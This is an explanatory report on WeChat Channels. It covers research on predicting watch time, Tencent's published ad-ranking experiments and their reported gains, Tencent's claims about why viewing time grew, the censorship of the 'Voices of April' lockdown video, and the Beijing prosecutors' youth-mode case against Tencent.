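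The fields the researchers used include the user, the device, the video's author, its background song and singer, and whether the user liked the video, forwarded it or read its comments. The logs also record watch time. They show what Channels recorded in 2021, but not how it weighted the signals. A contest's scoring rule ranks entrants, so its weights would not be the ones used in the live feed.

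Researchers still test prediction methods on the data. *Explicit Uncertainty Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction* (2025) did so, as did Liu and colleagues in September 2026. Liu and colleagues show why watch time is hard to interpret with the example of ten seconds of viewing, which is nearly all of a 12-second video but an early exit from a 60-second one. A feed that rewarded raw watch time would therefore favour long videos.

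Dividing watch time by the video's length is the obvious remedy, but it overcorrects. People who enjoy a long video still tend to watch a smaller part of it. Zhao and colleagues add that people need time to decide that they dislike something, so a few seconds of viewing may show no interest at all. They treat the expected watch time w as a mixture:

w = p × w⁺ + (1 − p) × w⁻

In this equation p is the probability that the user is interested. For videos of the same length, w⁺ is the average watch time of interested viewers and w⁻ that of uninterested ones. Solving for p gives the correction:

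p = (w − w⁻) / (w⁺ − w⁻)

Nobody labels viewers as interested or uninterested, so the researchers estimate each group's average watch time by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the watch times for each video length. They then smooth the results across neighbouring lengths.

In an invented example, interested viewers watch 15-second videos for an average of 14 seconds, and uninterested viewers watch them for 4. For 60-second videos, the averages are 40 and 10 seconds.

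| Video | Watch time | Share watched | Corrected interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 15 seconds | 12 seconds | 80% | (12 − 4) / 10 = 0.80 |
| B, 60 seconds | 16 seconds | 27% | (16 − 10) / 30 = 0.20 |
| C, 60 seconds | 37 seconds | 62% | (37 − 10) / 30 = 0.90 |

Ranking by raw watch time puts B ahead of A, even though the viewer gave up on B early. Ranking by the share watched puts A ahead of C, even though 37 seconds is close to how long a keen viewer would watch a one-minute video. The corrected figure avoids both errors.

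On the Channels data, a model trained on raw watch time ranked videos hardly better than chance, scoring 0.506 on a measure where random order scores 0.5. Training on the share of each video watched raised the score to 0.531. A refined version of the correction, designed to be less sensitive to errors in the two averages, reached 0.555. But the test had no independent record of what people liked. It counted viewers as interested if they watched for more than 18 seconds or finished a video of 18 seconds or less, so the correction was judged against another rule based on watch time.

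Zhao and colleagues ran the live test for a week in the video feeds of Huawei's browser, not on WeChat. Views that met a minimum standard rose by 8.35% on average. Mean watch time rose by 1.31%, with daily changes from −4.00% to +7.43%. The result suggests that the method can improve a real feed, but it isn't evidence that Channels uses it.

### Tencent's papers on Channels advertising

Tencent has published more about how it chooses ads for Channels. Its 2025 and 2026 papers report live tests in which a new system handles a random share of traffic and engineers compare its results with the existing system's. The main measure is gross merchandise volume (GMV), the value of transactions that Tencent attributes to the ads.

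*GPR* (2025), *Spend Search Where It Pays* (2026) and *UniVA* (2026) describe generative systems. In a common form of this approach, each ad has a short code made of tokens, which the model generates one at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence. This can combine the separate steps of an older system, and the final version in *UniVA* ranks ads as it generates them.

| Paper | Live result in Channels | Change in GMV |
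|---|---|---|
| *LFM4Ads* | Overall result for Channels | +1.18% |
| *GPR* | First full-scale launch | +2.11% |
| *Spend Search Where It Pays* | Five days, 5% of traffic | +1.23% |
| *UniVA* | 7–11 March 2026, 20% of traffic | +1.50% |

The gains cannot simply be added together, because the papers measure them against different baselines. *Spend Search Where It Pays*, for example, compares its method with a system that already generated ads but used beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial codes at each step. Beam search can discard an unlikely but valuable ad early, so the new method also estimates value during the search.

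*UniVA* reports that its first version raised GMV by 0.22%. A larger decoder increased the gain to 0.36%, and changing the codes to reflect commercial differences between ads increased it to 1.03%. *GPR* reports that GMV rose by 3.56% among one group of low-activity users. It also rose by 2.97% for ads no more than three days old and by 1.65% for older ones.

Ads and ordinary videos appear in the same feed but may be ranked for different goals. A system that maximises sales can favour an ad that few people enjoy if those few spend enough. Viewing time still matters for ads, and the retrieval model in *LFM4Ads* raised the average by 1.66% as well as raising GMV by 1.17%. This research doesn't reveal the weights used for ordinary videos, but it does show how quickly the underlying systems change. A registry entry as general as the one for Top Stories could stay accurate through all these replacements.

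*TGR* (2026) reports tests of a new ranking model, CCFormer, in five Tencent services. The tests ran for two weeks, with more than a million users a day in each test group. In one video feed, CCFormer replaced a ranker that engineers had refined for years. Video views rose by 3.47%, watch time by 1.29% and a measure of three-day activity by 1.93%. Tencent then moved all of that feed's traffic to the new model. The feed is labelled only "Scenario 1" in the results, so it could be Channels or another of Tencent's video services.

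## The growth of Channels and the disputes over it

When Tencent tested new recommendation models on random groups of users, watch time rose by one or two per cent. Total viewing time on Channels has grown far faster, tripling in the year to the fourth quarter of 2022 and still growing by more than a fifth a year in 2026. Tencent has repeatedly attributed this growth to better recommendation, but it has also credited new content and features.

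### Users and viewing time

KrASIA reported 200 million users for Channels while it was still in beta. The tables in Tencent's results don't list Channels users separately, only monthly accounts for the whole app. Tencent put that total at 1,449 million at the end of September 2026, 2% more than a year earlier.

Tencent (2022) reported that people spent more than 80% as much time on Channels as on Moments in the second quarter of 2022. By the fourth quarter, they were spending more time on Channels than on Moments, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2022* (2023). Time on Moments was broadly stable that quarter, so Channels does not seem to have grown by taking time away from Moments.

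Video views more than tripled in the year to the second quarter of 2022, and views based on AI recommendation rose more than fivefold. Daily uploads and active creators more than doubled. Tencent did not publish the share of views that came from AI recommendation, so the growth rates do not show how much of the increase came from it. Suppose total views exactly tripled and AI-recommended views rose exactly fivefold. If AI recommendation had accounted for 30% of views a year earlier, its share would have risen to 50%, and views from other sources would also have more than doubled. If its share had started at 50%, it would have risen to 83%, and views from other sources would not have grown.

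Live events also drew large audiences. In the second quarter of 2022, Tencent hosted a series of online concerts that each drew tens of millions of viewers, and 190 million people watched the state broadcaster's 2023 Spring Festival Gala on Channels. Many of these viewers probably came for a show they already knew about, so the size of the audiences is weak evidence of how well Channels recommends videos.

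### Advertising and shopping revenue

Tencent began placing ads in the Channels feed in July 2022, after a quarter in which its advertising revenue fell by 18%. Channels already earned some money from livestreams, but Tencent said the service's growth had contributed to higher server and bandwidth costs that year.

The first figure for Channels' advertising revenue came a year later. According to TechNode's *Tencent achieves 11% rise in quarterly revenue* (2023), Channels earned more than RMB3 billion from ads in the second quarter of 2023, and Tencent's total advertising revenue grew by 34%, which took it from RMB18.6 billion to about RMB25 billion. Channels therefore supplied about 12% of the total and, if it had earned almost nothing from ads a year earlier, nearly half of the increase. The net gain to Tencent may have been smaller, since some advertisers could have moved their spending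 from other parts of WeChat.

Later figures are mostly growth rates. Jiemian's *Tencent reports robust 2024 results with strong Q4, doubling down on AI* reports that Channels' advertising revenue rose by 60% in the fourth quarter of 2024. Revenue for all of Marketing Services, the segment that includes advertising, rose by 22% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026), and by 19% in the third. It fell by 1% from the second quarter to the third as online shops cut back on promotions, but Tencent reported that revenue from Channels and Mini Programs still grew.

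Advertising revenue can grow without better recommendation. Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) attributed the year's growth in advertising revenue to higher prices and to showing more ads. AI targeting helped to raise prices. The number of ads rose mainly because people used Channels and WeChat's search more, but also because Tencent slightly increased its ad load, the proportion of ads among the items people see. The company described its ad load as much lower than its competitors', so it could still earn more by increasing it.

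Shopping figures cover all of WeChat, not just Channels. Merchants' shops inside WeChat, which Tencent calls Mini Shops, can reach buyers through Channels, Official Accounts, Mini Programs and search. Jiemian reports that the value of their sales nearly doubled in 2024 while the number of orders rose by 125%, so the average order value fell by at least a tenth. A new gifting service was also becoming popular, so some orders may not have begun with a video. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended 31 March 2026* (2026) reports that sales were still growing rapidly in early 2026, and mentions incentives for brands and a way for frequent buyers to share coupons.

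Readers can't calculate Channels' total revenue from Tencent's results alone, because the company combines each part with income from other products. It reports the ads under Marketing Services, livestream revenue under Social Networks and Mini Shops fees under FinTech and Business Services.

### What Tencent credits for the growth

Since its annual results for 2023, Tencent has usually given reasons for the rise in viewing time.

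| Announcement | Total viewing time, compared with a year earlier | Tencent's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report for 2023 | Almost doubled | None given with the figure |
| Annual results for 2023 | More than doubled | Better recommendation algorithms |
| Annual results for 2024 | "Grew rapidly" | Better recommendation algorithms, more local content |
| Annual results for 2025 | Up more than 20% | Upgraded recommendation algorithms, richer content |
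| First quarter of 2026 | Up more than 20% | A larger recommendation model, better algorithms |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Up more than 20% | Content for younger users, upgraded interactive features, a new ranking system |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Up more than 20% | Links with Tencent's games, music and drama, which made younger users more active |

These figures put total viewing time in 2025 at more than 2.4 times that of 2022, even assuming no growth in 2024. WeChat was adding few accounts, so most of the extra time must have come from people who already used the app. Tencent said that daily users and time per user both rose in 2023, but did not say by how much.

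The reasons Tencent gives are plausible, but they do not separate the algorithm's effect from other causes. In 2026 the reported growth was "over 20%" in three successive quarters, while Tencent's explanation changed from the recommendation model to a mixture of causes and then to content alone. The model may still have contributed in the third quarter, since a comparison with the previous year would include whatever the larger model had added since the first quarter, and Tencent mentioned further improvements to content recommendation elsewhere in the same results. Tencent seems to have been listing what was new each quarter rather than estimating how much each change contributed.

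Such estimates would be hard to make even with Tencent's own data, because the causes interact. In a hypothetical example, people watch 100 million hours of video. A better ranking model alone would raise this to 105 million and better videos alone to 108 million, but both together would raise it to 120 million because the new model is good at finding the new videos. The model would then add 5 million hours if introduced before the videos and 12 million if introduced after them.

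Randomised tests isolate the effect of single changes, but the gains are small. The *TGR* test, which may not have involved Channels, found an improvement of 1.29%. Raising viewing time by more than 20% would take 15 successive improvements of that size. A company that constantly updates its models might manage this in a year, but Tencent has not published a series of tests that would confirm it.

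Tencent also has a financial reason to emphasise AI. In the first quarter of 2026 it told shareholders that spending on AI equipment had held back profit growth in Marketing Services, and that it was investing to deliver more relevant recommendations. A company defending a large expense is likely to mention the benefits. The claims may still be true, but shareholders have no separate measurement to compare them with.

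### The removal of "Voices of April"

Disputes about Channels can concern ranking, removal, the app's design, or fraud by the person who posted a video. Ranking determines how many people see an available video, while removal makes it unavailable to everyone. Complaints about design or fraud can also involve ranking. For example, some users may object that their contacts can see what they like, but Channels uses likes for friend recommendation, so hiding them would also change which videos people see. The best-documented dispute was about removal.

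In the early hours of 22 April 2022, during Shanghai's Covid-19 lockdown, a WeChat account called "Forever strawberry garden" posted a six-minute video, according to The China Project's *WeChat censorship of video detailing lockdown nightmare in Shanghai sparks outrage* (2022). The video, "Voices of April", set more than 20 audio recordings against black-and-white pictures of the city. The recordings include officials' press conferences and the voices of truck drivers, quarantine workers and residents short of food, according to Global Voices' *The censorship of Shanghai citizens in lockdown sparks an uproar* (2022), which also reports that China's censors issued a comprehensive order to remove the video the same day.

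Censors removed the video quickly but not completely. They also disabled searches for its title, according to South China Morning Post's *Voice of April*, and people responded by changing the title or making other small alterations before reposting it. A blogger described many versions passing through WeChat groups. Rest of World's *Cyber protests swelled around the Shanghai lockdown, then vanished* (2022) reports that people made new variations to keep the video circulating on Channels after it had already reached millions of views.

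People used Channels, among other places, to evade the removal, but it is unclear whether its algorithm helped the video spread. Users could forward the video in group chats, but liking a copy in Channels could also have shown it to their friends. The reported views are not broken down by route.

The algorithm's part in suppressing the video is clearer, because the feed can't recommend a video that Tencent has deleted, however many people want to watch it. Knowing how Tencent found the copies would have been more useful than knowing the weight of every signal in the Channels algorithm, which would not have helped anyone predict the deletion. A filter that compared sound or pictures might catch a renamed copy that a filter looking only for the title would miss.

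Tencent could also have left some copies of the video online and shown them to fewer people, a ranking decision that would have been much harder to detect. The reports describe deletion and blocked searches, which are enough to explain the protests even if Tencent did not demote the video. Searches for this report found no public reply from the company.

### The case over WeChat's youth mode

On 6 August 2021, prosecutors in Beijing's Haidian district announced a civil public-interest suit against Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems, the subsidiary that later filed the Top Stories algorithm. They alleged that WeChat's youth mode, which restricts the app for young users, broke the law on the protection of minors. Shine's *Beijing prosecutors file lawsuit against Tencent over WeChat's 'youth mode'* reports that Tencent had introduced the mode in October 2020 and that the prosecutors did not explain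 how it broke the law.

The prosecutors' case against Tencent had not yet gone ahead as a lawsuit when news outlets reported it as one. Caixin's *Beijing Prosecutor Mulls Civil Action Against Tencent for Alleged Harm to Youth* (2021) explains that the announcement gave interested parties 30 days to respond before the suit could proceed. No court had ruled on the prosecutors' allegation at that point.

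Tencent replied promptly and did not publicly contest the allegation. In a post quoted by Reuters' *Tencent will inspect WeChat's 'youth mode'* (2021), the WeChat team promised to "earnestly inspect and check" the mode's functions, accept users' suggestions and respond sincerely to the suit. Deng reported in the South China Morning Post that WeChat had also formed a task force to oversee changes to the app. Searches did not find the outcome of the suit.

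The case is sometimes relevant to discussions of Channels because youth mode is part of the same app, but it is weak evidence about the feed. The prosecutors did not specify the breach, so they could have been objecting to payments, games, videos or the way parents switched the mode on. Even a complaint about videos might have concerned which ones young people could open at all, rather than how the feed ranked the videos that youth mode allowed.

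### Why disputes about ranking are hard to find

Searches found no well-documented dispute about how Channels ranks videos, and no regulator's order or penalty that names the feed. The campaign of 2024 and 2025 addressed ranking, but its published results mostly concerned other companies.

People may still have had cause to complain. They can photograph and share the error message left by a deleted video, as they did in April 2022, but the maker of a video that the feed rarely shows sees only a low view count. The maker cannot tell whether the model predicted little interest, the first viewers swiped past the video, or someone at Tencent reduced its reach. Outsiders could post near-identical videos from many accounts and compare the results, but they would need to allow for each account's followers and contacts.
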